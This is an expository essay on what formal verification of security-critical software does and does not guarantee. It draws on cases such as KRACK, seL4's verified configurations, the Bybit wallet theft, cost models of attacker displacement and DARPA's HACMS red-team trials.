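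The 2005 proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but its model did not describe when a client installs the key or what happens to the packet numbers. The attack, known as KRACK, made a client install a key twice. The model did not include this ability, so the attack did not show that the proof was wrong. Developers fixed the problem by having clients keep their packet numbers if the key is already in use. In 2020, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a more detailed analysis that included packet numbers, repeated messages and key installation. They used the Tamarin protocol prover to show that the patched protocol resists such attacks.

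The problem with TLS 1.3 was an assumption about who holds a key. Two computers that share a secret key can use it to connect over TLS without certificates. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) describes an attack on two such computers, Alice and Bob, that can each act as client or server. When Alice tries to connect to Bob, the attacker sends her messages back to her. Alice's own server knows the key, so it answers correctly, and Alice believes she is connected to Bob although she is connected to herself. If she asks Bob to delete a file, she might delete her own copy.

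The existing proofs assumed that each key belonged to one client and one server, so the attacker in the model could not reflect a message to a computer that played both roles. Guidance published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2022 addresses this by limiting each shared key to one computer in the client role and one in the server role. Proofs that rely on this assumption hold if whoever sets up the keys follows the guidance. Another solution is to include both computers' identities when calculating the key.

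### Assumed mathematical hardness

Almost all proofs about cryptographic protocols also assume that the attacker can't solve certain mathematical problems. For a signature scheme, the proof typically shows that

if an attacker can forge a signature in time t, someone can solve problem P in roughly time t

This makes the scheme about as secure as P is hard, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers rely on experts having tried and failed to solve them.

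HAWK was a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Its security depended on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious weakness. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

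Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK was not yet in use, so the discovery did not put anyone's signatures at risk.

A verified implementation of HAWK would have been just as vulnerable. Proofs that its code is functionally correct and constant-time would not depend on the lattice problems being hard, so they would still hold after the attack. The missing ability was knowledge of a better algorithm, which no one can add to a model before somebody finds it. Designers can reduce the risk by combining two schemes that depend on different problems, so that an attacker has to break both. OpenSSH does this when it agrees on keys, by pairing an older elliptic-curve method with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers.

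## Configuration, deployment and operators

The owner of a verified system decides which options to build it with, which devices to attach and who can approve changes. Any of these decisions can put the system outside what its proof covers, even if the proof models the attacker completely. June Andronick heads Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* warns against assuming that anyone who has downloaded seL4 has a verified kernel, that any system built on a verified kernel isolates its programs, or that such a system has no bugs.

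### Which builds of seL4 have proofs

Each seL4 proof applies to a particular combination of processor and build options. The table combines the list in seL4's *Verified Configurations* with two proofs that Proofcraft (2026) finished later, in June and August 2026. Its information on the check of compiled code on RISC-V comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Hypervisor mode lets seL4 host guest operating systems, and the mixed-criticality (MCS) option supports systems that run critical real-time tasks alongside less critical ones.

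| Build | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code | System initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | No | Begun |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive board | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |
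| 32-bit x86, or one kernel shared by several cores | No | No | No | No |

On 64-bit x86, the kernel has been proved to follow its specification, but nobody has proved that this isolates programs from one another. The x86 proof also leaves out the fast path, the optimised code for the kernel's most frequent operations. The verification does not cover startup, debugging interfaces or address translation for devices in any build.

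seL4's proof coverage has grown quickly. In 2024, 18 of its 32 configurations had proofs, and by November 2025 every Arm board it supported had a verified build. According to seL4's *Supported platforms*, most RISC-V boards still have no verified build, including Cheshire and CVA6, the hardware researchers use to develop time protection.

Owners who choose an unverified build of seL4 risk serious security flaws. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0 describe a flaw in x86 builds that host 64-bit guests, where a malicious guest working with the program that manages it could make the kernel jump to an address of the attacker's choice and run code with full privileges. The seL4 (2025) notes for version 14.0.0 describe another x86 flaw, present since version 4.0.0, that let a program with the right capabilities crash the whole system.

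The July 2026 release also fixed two flaws that affected verified builds, both in operations that the proofs assume are correct. On 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, a program could map a page of memory, remove the page table behind it, and ask the kernel to clean the cache for that page. The kernel then accessed an address that was no longer mapped and crashed. The project rates this flaw as critical, although it describes the defects in unverified code as "small".

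The second flaw was in hypervisor mode, where the kernel did not save and restore the PAR_EL1 register when it switched threads. One guest system could therefore overwrite a value that another was about to read. Like the exclusive monitor in the flaw Lyons found, this register lay outside what the proofs cover. The flaw was still present on 64-bit Arm after Proofcraft finished the integrity proof for that architecture.

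A later release, seL4 17.0.0, followed an audit of unverified builds and the unproved code in verified builds. Anthropic reported some of the problems fixed in that release.

### Devices that write to memory directly

A device with direct memory access (DMA) can overwrite a verified kernel without exploiting any bug in it. A network card shows how:

1. The driver writes a physical memory address into the card's registers.
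2. A packet arrives, and the card copies it to that address.
3. The processor's memory management unit enforces the kernel's page tables, but it checks only the processor's own accesses, so it does not block the copy.

If the address belongs to one of the kernel's page tables, the packet's sender chooses the table's new contents. A hostile driver can use this to give itself access to all of memory.

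An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU, applies similar checks to devices' memory accesses. It uses its own tables to translate the addresses that devices use, and blocks any address the tables do not allow. A hostile driver can then direct its device only to memory granted to that device.

Restricting DMA with an IOMMU makes an attack much harder, but it does not satisfy the proof's assumption about DMA, because seL4's proofs leave out the IOMMU and the code that manages it. The system's owner has to trust that hardware and code instead of every DMA driver. This option is not available on some boards, and seL4 lists no support for the SMMU, Arm's IOMMU, on the Sabre Lite, the board with the most complete set of proofs.

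The seL4 project says its proofs hold for a system only if the driver of every DMA device is formally verified. Even without DMA, a driver on some architectures can halt the system by writing to a read-only device register. For such drivers, the project accepts either formal verification or a verified wrapper that checks each access before it reaches the device.

The same idea could work for DMA. A wrapper would hold the only access to the card's registers and start a transfer of n bytes at address a only if

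[a, a + n) ⊆ buffer

where buffer is the memory set aside for the device. Its proof could be much smaller than a proof of the whole driver, because it would not have to show that the network works. But many devices read further addresses from a list in memory, so the wrapper would also have to keep that list where the driver could not change it after the check.

### capDL and the verified initialiser

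A kernel can enforce its access rules perfectly and still provide no isolation if someone gives a hostile program the wrong capability. The integrity theorem requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between the scheduler's domains, which are partitions with their own time slices. It does not guarantee secrecy between two programs in the same domain, however carefully the owner separates their memory.

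When seL4 starts, it gives control of the remaining memory and devices to a single initial program, which has to create all the others and distribute capabilities among them. To guard against mistakes at this stage, the project uses capDL, a language for describing which program holds which capability. According to the seL4 project, a verified initialiser reads the description at boot and sets up a system that provably conforms to it. A reviewer can then compare the description with the intended policy without having to read the setup code.

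The initialiser will carry out any description it is given, even a bad one, so somebody still has to check that the description grants only the intended rights. capDL suits systems whose structure is fixed in advance. A system that creates programs while running needs a component with broad powers to do so, and an attacker who takes over that component gains those powers.

According to the security notes for recent releases, systems built with Microkit and CAmkES, two frameworks for systems with a fixed structure, generally don't give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the cache crash or the older x86 crash. In such a system, a sensible distribution of capabilities would have protected the owner from these bugs, which the proofs did not cover. However, the full proof of initialisation exists only for the Sabre Lite, though Proofcraft has started on 64-bit Arm.

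### Changes for the proof and changes that stop attacks

To verify a system, developers usually alter its code to make a proof possible, and owners must accept restrictions that the proof assumes. Murray and van Oorschot ask how many of these changes improve security. They call the set of changes a proof needs P and the set that would stop real attacks A. They suspect that most researchers imagine P and A are nearly the same. V is the part of P that introduces weaknesses the proof cannot detect. The table gives a plausible example of each case from seL4.

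| Changes | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In both P and A | Help the proof and stop attacks | Fixes for kernel bugs that the verification exposed |
| In P only | Help the proof but stop no attack | Disabling interrupts where nobody would use them to leak data |
| In A only | Stop attacks that the proof can't detect | Clearing branch predictions between threads |
| In V | Help the proof but add a weakness | The partition scheduler, if it creates a timing channel |

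seL4 does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so its confidentiality proof requires the owner to turn off interrupts from devices. Drivers must then keep asking their devices whether anything has happened. That is reasonable for an owner who fears deliberate leaks. But Murray and van Oorschot describe a system called the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, whose components all come from trusted authors and need protection only against accidental leaks. It needs isolated memory but could safely use interrupts. If it does, the theorem no longer applies, even to memory. One might expect a version of the theorem to hold for such systems, they write, but in 2018 nobody had proved one, and they left open whether anyone could.

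The partition scheduler is harder to judge. It stops information from leaking through the choice of which partition runs next, but may have opened a new leak through the timing of the switch. The change could then belong to both A and V, a possibility Murray and van Oorschot allow for.

Until 2026, the scheduler also required owners to compile one fixed schedule into the kernel and keep it for the system's whole life, a restriction that had little to do with attacks. Proofcraft says this made the confidentiality guarantee hard to use. In June of that year it delivered a verified way to load schedules at runtime, so a system can use long time slices while virtual machines start and shorter ones afterwards. Some of the changes in P therefore reflect the state of the proof at the time, and further proof work can remove them.

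Proofs of protocols raise the same problem. In 2018, Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse its two phases separately with standard methods. Their proof covers only the modified protocol, which loses WireGuard's fast one-round-trip start. Murray and van Oorschot could not tell whether the message stops a real attack or only helps the proof. They use Virgil Gligor's term "dangling proof" for a proof about a version nobody runs.

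In the worst case, P and A have nothing in common. That is not true of seL4, since many of the bugs that its original verification found could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The proofs for the MCS option also exposed some of the problems fixed in version 16.0.0. But nobody has measured the size of the overlap, because that would require knowing the attacks a system will face, including those nobody has invented yet.

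### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft until then. Two weeks earlier, according to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the company's engineer Josselin Feist had predicted that any billion-dollar theft would come from a failure of operational security, not from a flaw in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain).

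Bybit kept the money in a wallet made by Safe. The wallet is a smart contract that carries out a transaction only if enough of its owners have signed it, which for Bybit meant at least three. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how the attackers, the North Korean state group Lazarus, obtained those signatures:

1. They compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website where owners prepare transactions. Hacken's *Bybit Hack* dates the change to two days before the theft. The altered code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
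2. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet for signing. It then put the original details back, so the next signer saw a routine transfer too.
3. The attackers submitted the substituted transaction with the signatures. The contract checked them and found them valid.
4. The transaction used delegatecall, an operation that runs another contract's code on the wallet's own storage. The attackers' code overwrote the stored address that told the wallet which program to run.
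5. The wallet now ran the attackers' program, which let them take the funds.

A careful signer might have noticed the change, because signing devices that could display the details would have shown the operation type as 1 (delegatecall) instead of 0 (call). But the rest was a long string of digits that few people could read, and Bybit had already approved a legitimate delegatecall in January.

Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in the contract. Whether anyone had formally verified the contract depends on its version. Safe credits Runtime Verification with checking version 1.0.0, the only version labeled "formal verification" in Safe's list of audits. Runtime Verification examined the compiled contract, including its signature checks, and found that in an early version a malicious owner could have reused one set of signatures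 to repeat a transaction. G0 Group audited versions 1.1.1 to 1.3.0. Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) reports a formal verification that finished in January 2025, but Certora published it in June, after the theft.

*Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, by Cryptomedication, gives the address of the program that Bybit's wallet ran before the theft. The address appears to belong to version 1.1.1, so Bybit was probably using an audited successor to a verified contract, and it would be wrong to call the theft an attack on verified code.

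A proof of the signature rule would have made no difference, because the rule was never broken. Three owners did sign the transaction that the contract carried out. A different specification might have helped, but nobody could have proved that Safe's contract never runs outside code, because Safe designed it to do so. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only make transfers, with details that a signing device could display in readable form. Such a contract would also be easier to verify, and it would have made the substituted transaction impossible.

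They also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy. This could have raised an alarm while the signatures were being collected. But Safe's contract accepted a fully signed transaction from anyone, so the service could have blocked the theft only if the contract had also required its approval.

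## How an attacker chooses among the remaining routes

Attackers can go around a well-protected part of a system, as the Bybit thieves did, so closing one route stops them only if the others cost too much. A simple model estimates how many attackers closing a route is likely to stop.

### The price of an attack

Let cᵢ be the cost of exploiting route i, including the attacker's time, equipment and risk of punishment. Let V be the prize, the amount the attacker expects to gain. The attacker picks the cheapest route, and attacks if

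V > min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Bruce Schneier used the same rule in *Attack Trees* (1999). If an attacker can choose between methods, the attack costs as much as the cheapest method. If a method needs several steps, it costs the sum of those steps. The owner of a safe that holds $100,000 can ignore any attack that costs more than that.

The cheapest route costs an attacker c₁, and the next cheapest costs c₂. If verification removes any route other than the cheapest, every attacker carries on as before. If it removes the cheapest, the minimum cost of an attack rises to c₂. Attackers whose prize is worth between c₁ and c₂ then give up, and those with a larger prize switch to the second route (displacement).

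Sometimes verification makes a route more expensive without closing it. If the route still costs less than c₂, the cost of the next cheapest route, attackers either pay more for the same route or give up. Raising its cost beyond c₂ has no further effect, because attackers switch to the other route.

The number of attackers in each group depends on how large their prizes are. For illustration, assume that the share of attackers with a prize above x falls as 1/x, so that half as many have a prize above $200,000 as above $100,000. Among those who would have attacked before the proof, the displaced share is

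(1/c₂) / (1/c₁) = c₁/c₂

If the two routes cost $100,000 and $400,000, the proof moves 25% of the attackers to the second route and stops the other 75%. If the second route costs only $110,000, 91% move to it. The table repeats this calculation for prizes that fall off more slowly or more quickly, with the first route's cost, c₁, fixed at $100,000.

| Share of attackers with a prize above x falls as | Displaced if c₂ is $110,000 | Displaced if c₂ is $400,000 |
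|---|---|---|
| 1/√x | 95% | 50% |
| 1/x | 91% | 25% |
| 1/x² | 83% | 6% |

If the two routes cost nearly the same, most attackers switch under all three assumptions.

A proof that closes one route may stop few attackers until another route is closed too. Suppose three routes cost $100,000, $110,000 and $400,000, and the number of attackers whose prize is worth more than x dollars is proportional to 1/x. Removing only the $110,000 route stops nobody, and removing only the $100,000 route stops 9% of attackers. Removing both stops 75%.

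In *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), Klein, Andronick and colleagues argue that proof can leave attackers only routes "too expensive for anyone but well-funded state actors". In the model, this means c₂ is larger than almost every prize, and a proof about the first route can't show that. They acknowledge that proof does not address password phishing, which can be cheap. Their claim is therefore more convincing for an embedded controller than for a system whose users have passwords.

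### Displaced, stopped and reduced harm

Stopping most attackers does not always prevent most of the harm. Let h₁ and h₂ be the harm that one successful attack does by each route. If prizes fall off as 1/x, the harm that remains after the proof, as a fraction of the harm before it, is

(c₁/c₂) × (h₂/h₁)

If the first route costs $100,000 and the second costs $400,000, a quarter of the harm remains when both routes are equally harmful. If the second route does a tenth as much harm as the first, only 2.5% remains. But if it does five times as much, total harm rises by 25%, even though three quarters of the attackers have given up. Harm can rise because attackers choose a route by what they gain and pay, and the victim may lose far more than the attacker gains.

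Verification can also reduce the harm from a successful attack. Klein and colleagues describe tests on an unmanned Boeing helicopter that used seL4 to separate critical functions from a Linux virtual machine. The testers had full control of Linux but could not break out of it to affect the helicopter's behaviour.

*Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes similar effects in the economics of burglary by comparing iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. The bars may send a burglar to another house. The safe can't do that because it is hidden from the street, but it reduces what a burglar takes. If every household buys a safe, burglary becomes less profitable and some burglars give up.

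When attacks on a system stop, its owner can't easily tell whether the attackers gave up or moved to someone else's system. The owner benefits equally either way, but victims as a group benefit only if the attackers gave up. A drop in attacks on verified systems would therefore not show that verification had reduced total harm.

The size of the prize also depends on how many systems share a flaw. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, model a thief who uses one unknown flaw to rob one organisation after another until somebody discovers and patches it. Let g be the expected profit from each theft, after allowing for failure and punishment, and d the probability that a theft exposes the flaw. The flaw is then worth

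g + (1 − d)g + (1 − d)²g + … = g/d

If g is $5,000 and d is 1%, the flaw is worth $500,000, far more than the thief could take from any single victim. Doubling the chance of detection halves the flaw's value.

A bug in a widely used kernel exposes many systems at once, whereas a configuration mistake usually exposes only one owner. If verification removes the kernel bug, a thief may have to pay for a new route into each system, and a $20,000 route is not worth using on a system that yields $5,000. Few attacks could then move to the remaining routes, even though each is cheap compared with finding a kernel bug. But this does not apply to flaws in processors or popular unverified libraries, which many systems also share.

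### When it is rational to wait for attacks

Owners rarely know what each route costs an attacker. In 2009, Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore published the iterated weakest link, a model in which an owner can learn about these costs from attacks. In each round, the owner decides which routes to block. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest open route if doing so is profitable. The owner then sees which route the attacker used and can block it in the next round.

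Böhme and Moore (2010) give results for an asset worth $1 million with 25 possible routes, where each attack takes $25,000. The owner expects the cheapest route to cost an attacker $15,000 and each further route to cost $1,000 more. The true costs vary randomly around these estimates. The table compares an owner who must choose all defences at once with one who can add more later.

| Standard deviation of true costs | Routes blocked, one chance | Rounds with an attack | Routes blocked at first, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
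|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

An owner who knows the costs blocks the 11 routes that cost $25,000 or less. An owner who is slightly unsure and has only one chance blocks an extra route to be safe. An owner who is more unsure is so likely to block the wrong routes that blocking none is better.

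An owner who can respond later should start with fewer defences and accept some attacks. At a standard deviation of $1,000, this raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%, because the owner spends less on defending routes that nobody would have used.

Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, list the conditions that make this kind of waiting rational. The owner must be unsure which routes attackers can best exploit, and must be able to survive an attack and respond afterwards. The one-off cost of changing defences must also be small. Böhme and Moore add that their model counts only the owner's losses, so waiting that is rational for the owner may be bad for other people.

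An attacker has less reason to wait before using flaws in some of the layers that proofs leave out. An owner may be unable to repair a processor flaw without replacing the processor. A side-channel attack may leave no trace, so the owner does not learn which route to block. Waiting makes more sense for a flaw like the crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which an owner would notice quickly and could easily fix.

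Heitzenrater and colleagues extend the model to include work done before release. Design reviews and tests reduce the owner's uncertainty and widen the gaps between the costs of successive routes. In their example, eight reviews and 24 tests multiply the original $1,000 gap by

√(1 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 24) = √13 ≈ 3.6

where 0.6 and 0.3 are the assumed effectiveness of each review and test. Only three routes then cost less than $25,000 (about $15,000, $18,600 and $22,200), so the best number to block after release is 3 instead of 11.

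The researchers chose this formula for its general shape and did not fit it to data. They didn't model proofs, although a proof should have a similar effect on the routes it covers. A published list of assumptions, like seL4's, also helps an owner find the remaining routes, but it doesn't include the cost of exploiting them.

### Costs that attackers and owners have to guess

Real attackers don't know all the costs either. An attacker who doesn't realise that a proof has closed the first route might spend c₁ on it before finding out. The attacker can't recover that money, so they still switch if V is greater than c₂. The displaced share stays the same, but in the example each of these attackers has wasted $100,000.

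Publicising a proof saves attackers this effort but may persuade some to leave the system alone. In *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009) find that owners of well-protected systems can deter attackers by advertising that protection, because attackers who want money prefer weaker targets. In *Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions*, they find that a security measure has a stronger effect when attackers can compare targets and switch between them. Owners therefore have a reason to advertise a proof even if doing so only sends attackers to other systems.

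An owner who uses a single best guess for c₂ will tend to underestimate displacement. Suppose c₁ is $100,000 and c₂ is equally likely to be $110,000 or $400,000. The average c₂ is $255,000, which gives a displaced share of 39%. But the displaced share is 91% if c₂ is $110,000 and 25% if it is $400,000, so the expected share is 58%.

### Routes that share steps or code

The model also treats routes as independent, but many attacks have a step in common. An attacker might get a program onto a machine through an email, a browser or a stolen password, and then use a kernel bug to take control. Removing the kernel bugs closes all these routes, and the easiest one left may be much harder. This is an advantage of proving that a whole class of bugs is absent, since fixing one bug may leave another that is almost as easy to exploit.

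In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) found an extreme case in Internet Explorer 7. The public attack code for one flaw was essentially a rearrangement of the code for another, with different variable names. Someone who had attacked one flaw could attack the other with almost no extra work, so fixing only one would have stopped hardly anyone.

Verification can also make another route cheaper, as seL4's partition scheduler may have done.

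### Attackers who keep their old methods

Someone who specialises in kernel bugs may not know how to attack a memory bus. If learning or buying a new method costs s, an attacker switches only if V is greater than c₂ + s, and the displaced share falls to

c₁ / (c₂ + s)

With routes that cost $100,000 and $110,000, a switching cost of $90,000 reduces the displaced share from 91% to 50%.

Allodi and colleagues found that attackers are slow to change methods. They studied up to three years of attacks on each of more than a million computers, using data from the security company Symantec, and found that about 20% of pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart used the same exploit. They argue that a new exploit is expensive to develop, so attackers who target large numbers of machines keep using an old one as long as enough machines remain vulnerable.

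This is only indirect evidence about verification. The attackers in the study could keep using their old exploits because many owners had not installed patches, whereas a proof can rule out a route on every machine that runs the verified code. The data dates from 2013 or earlier, and the model does not cover well-funded groups that choose specific targets. Mass attackers often buy or rent exploits instead of writing them, so switching to a new route may be cheap once somebody sells an attack on it, and AI may make it even cheaper.

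### Leaks that give no control

Routes may also differ in how much an attacker gains from them. The attacker then chooses the route with the largest Vᵢ − cᵢ, which is not always the one with the smallest cᵢ. A side channel only reveals data, so by itself it is useless to someone who wants to crash a helicopter, but someone who wants an encryption key may gain as much from it as from taking over the kernel.

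Suppose verification removes a kernel bug that cost $100,000 to exploit. The remaining routes are a side channel that costs $110,000 and leaks secrets, and a fault attack that costs $400,000 and gives full control. A fifth of the attackers who would have used the bug want secrets, and the rest want control. If the share of attackers in each group whose prize is worth more than x is proportional to 1/x, 91% of those who want secrets switch to the side channel, but only 25% of those who want control switch to the fault attack. Overall, 38% switch to another route and the rest give up.

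However, a leaked secret can sometimes be used to gain control. If the side channel reveals an administrator's password and using it costs another $20,000, an attacker can take control for $130,000. The displaced share among attackers who want control then rises from 25% to 77%. So an owner who cares only about integrity still has to consider side channels if the system holds passwords or signing keys that let someone change it.

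## Whether attacks have moved or been prevented

The cost model predicts when a proof will lead attackers to switch to another route, but only records of attacks can show how often they do. The public record for verified systems contains many flaws published by researchers, both in the systems and in the layers their proofs leave out, but almost no break-ins by real attackers.

### Research findings and real compromises

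Researchers discovered nearly all the attacks on verified systems described so far, so these findings show which attacks are possible but not which ones attackers would choose. Researchers often picked a system because somebody had proved it secure, and they don't need to make a profit. An attack that requires 4 billion signatures from the victim is worth publishing even though few thieves would attempt it.

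seL4's security notices belong with the research findings. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a flaw in unverified Arm builds that combine hypervisor mode with several processor cores. A program that controlled a virtual processor not yet attached to a thread could crash the kernel by sending it an interrupt. The notice warns owners to upgrade but does not report that anyone had used the flaw.

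There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker breaking into a deployed system by violating a property proved for its kernel, compiler or cryptographic library. There also seems to be no confirmed case of criminals using a timing channel or Rowhammer to get around such a proof. The Bybit theft comes closest, but the thieves did not break the wallet's signature rule.

How much this absence shows depends on how many systems were exposed and how many break-ins would have become public. Let λ be the average number of compromises per system per year, N the number of system-years, and d the share of compromises that somebody detects and publishes. If compromises are independent, the chance of an empty public record is

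e^(−λdN)

If systems are compromised at a rate of λ per system-year and a fraction d of compromises become public, the chance of seeing no public compromise in N system-years is about e^(−λdN). This falls below 5% when λ is greater than about 3/(dN). With 10,000 system-years and half of all compromises made public, an empty record would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above 0.06% a year. If only 1% became public, it would rule out only rates above 3%.

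Nobody has published good estimates of N or d for seL4. Military users have reasons not to disclose break-ins, and some attacks leave no trace. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a missing bounds check in the OpenSSL library that let attackers read secret keys. Users could not tell afterwards whether anyone had attacked them.

HACL\* has far more exposure because Firefox and Linux use it. But someone attacking a browser can usually look for a flaw in its much larger unverified parts. A clean record for the cryptography could therefore mean that the proofs worked or that attackers found something easier.

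### The HACMS trials

The closest thing to an experiment is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It hired professional penetration testers, called the Red Team, to attack vehicles before and after other researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software. The vehicles included two aircraft, a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

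The Red Team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, including their documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The testers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that they compromised the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attacks like those on the quadcopter, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

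The researchers then rebuilt the software in three phases of 18 months each, and the Red Team assessed the results after each phase.

| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, documentation and source code | Took control of the quadcopter and compromised the helicopter |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, design documents and source code, remote access only | No break-in |
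| Phase 2, both aircraft | Six weeks, source code, and full control of a Linux partition on board | Disabled the camera software but could not escape the partition |
| Phase 3, helicopter in flight | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

In Phase 1, the team replaced most of the quadcopter's software and wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language whose type system prevents memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually take effect. An attacker could still jam the radio, so the proofs did not guarantee that the operator could always control the aircraft.

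In Phase 2, the quadcopter had two computers, one for flight control and one for communications and the camera. The second computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux and the camera software. The Red Team received root (administrator) access to Linux, which let them run any code there. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly.

In one test, the Red Team attacked from inside the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera application, as the researchers had expected, but flight control continued normally.

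*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes the helicopter's final test, in February 2017. Attack software came from the camera and from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The helicopter completed its course, and the safety pilot on board did not touch the controls. According to Cofer and colleagues, the attack from the camera tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace, while the USB attack tried to spread from the data-logging software to other parts of the mission computer.

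### What the trials can attribute to proof

The difference between the original and rebuilt vehicles was large, but the researchers changed several things at once. The original quadcopter had no effective security, and its radio link was unencrypted. The rebuilt version added authentication and used a different processor and a memory-safe language. At the end of Phase 1, it also supported only about 80% of the original's navigation between GPS waypoints, so there was somewhat less software to attack.

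seL4 did not run on the quadcopter until Phase 2, so the first result shows nothing about seL4's proofs. Most of the new flight software did not have a full correctness proof either. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that Ivory protects against crashes and memory errors but does not by itself show that a program does what its designers intended.

Phase 2 tested seL4 more directly, because the Red Team started inside one partition and tried to reach another. But it did not test the same partitions on an unverified kernel. The Red Team might have failed there too, because splitting a system into small parts can stop many attacks even without a proof. The result therefore does not separate the effect of the proof from that of the partitions.

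The number of trials was also small. If an attack team has probability p of breaking into a system in one assessment, the chance that it fails in k independent assessments is (1 − p)ᵏ. Three failures out of three rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a success rate above

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

This estimate is rough because the actual assessments used different versions of the software and were not independent. It also does not account for how much a skilled team can learn in six weeks with the source code. Even so, a few failed attacks cannot show that later ones will fail.

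The published results cover only some routes of attack. Fisher and colleagues write that HACMS assumed correct hardware and excluded attacks that needed physical access. HACMS focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. Cofer and colleagues also excluded radio jamming and the theft of an authorised operator's identity. An operator could legitimately order a military drone to crash, so software could not treat such an order as an attack.

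Timing channels are a more troubling omission. The quadcopter's encryption component ran on the same computer as the Linux partition that the Red Team controlled. seL4's proofs do not rule out timing leaks between the two, and an attacker who learned the encryption keys might have been able to send commands that the aircraft would accept. The published accounts describe no attempt to steal the keys through timing, so the Red Team's failure to disrupt the flight within six weeks does not show that the keys were safe.

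The rebuilt vehicles still contained unverified code on which security depended. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of its hardware. The tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified, and the proof of the program that distributed access rights at startup covered a precise model but not the implementation. A Red Team with full documentation could have looked for mistakes in any of these, and Cofer and colleagues say it found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt portions of either aircraft. This is some evidence that attacking through unverified code had also become harder.

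In its final report, the Red Team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove security. DARPA goes further and suggests that a proof of correct behaviour means nobody can hack the software, a claim the trials do not support.

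### DEF CON and later tests

In August 2021, DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded, according to DARPA's programme manager Ray Richards. Visitors could do whatever they liked to the camera software, including crashing its virtual machine, but could not reach the flight controls. The operators could recover the camera by restarting the virtual machine remotely. Safety rules prevented the drone from flying at the event.

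DARPA also showed a video of an attack on a conventional version of the drone. The attackers entered through an unpatched flaw in the camera software, then overwrote the encryption keys that protected the operator's link and flew the drone to their own base. The secure version prevented attackers from getting from the camera software to the keys.

Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's creators, announced that its verified security had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". The conference challenge is weaker evidence than the Red Team's work, because visitors have little time and it is unclear how many made a serious attempt. Anyone with a valuable attack on seL4 would also have had a reason to keep it secret. DARPA wrote in 2025 that the HACMS system had still never been successfully hacked, but few attackers have much to gain from hacking a research vehicle.

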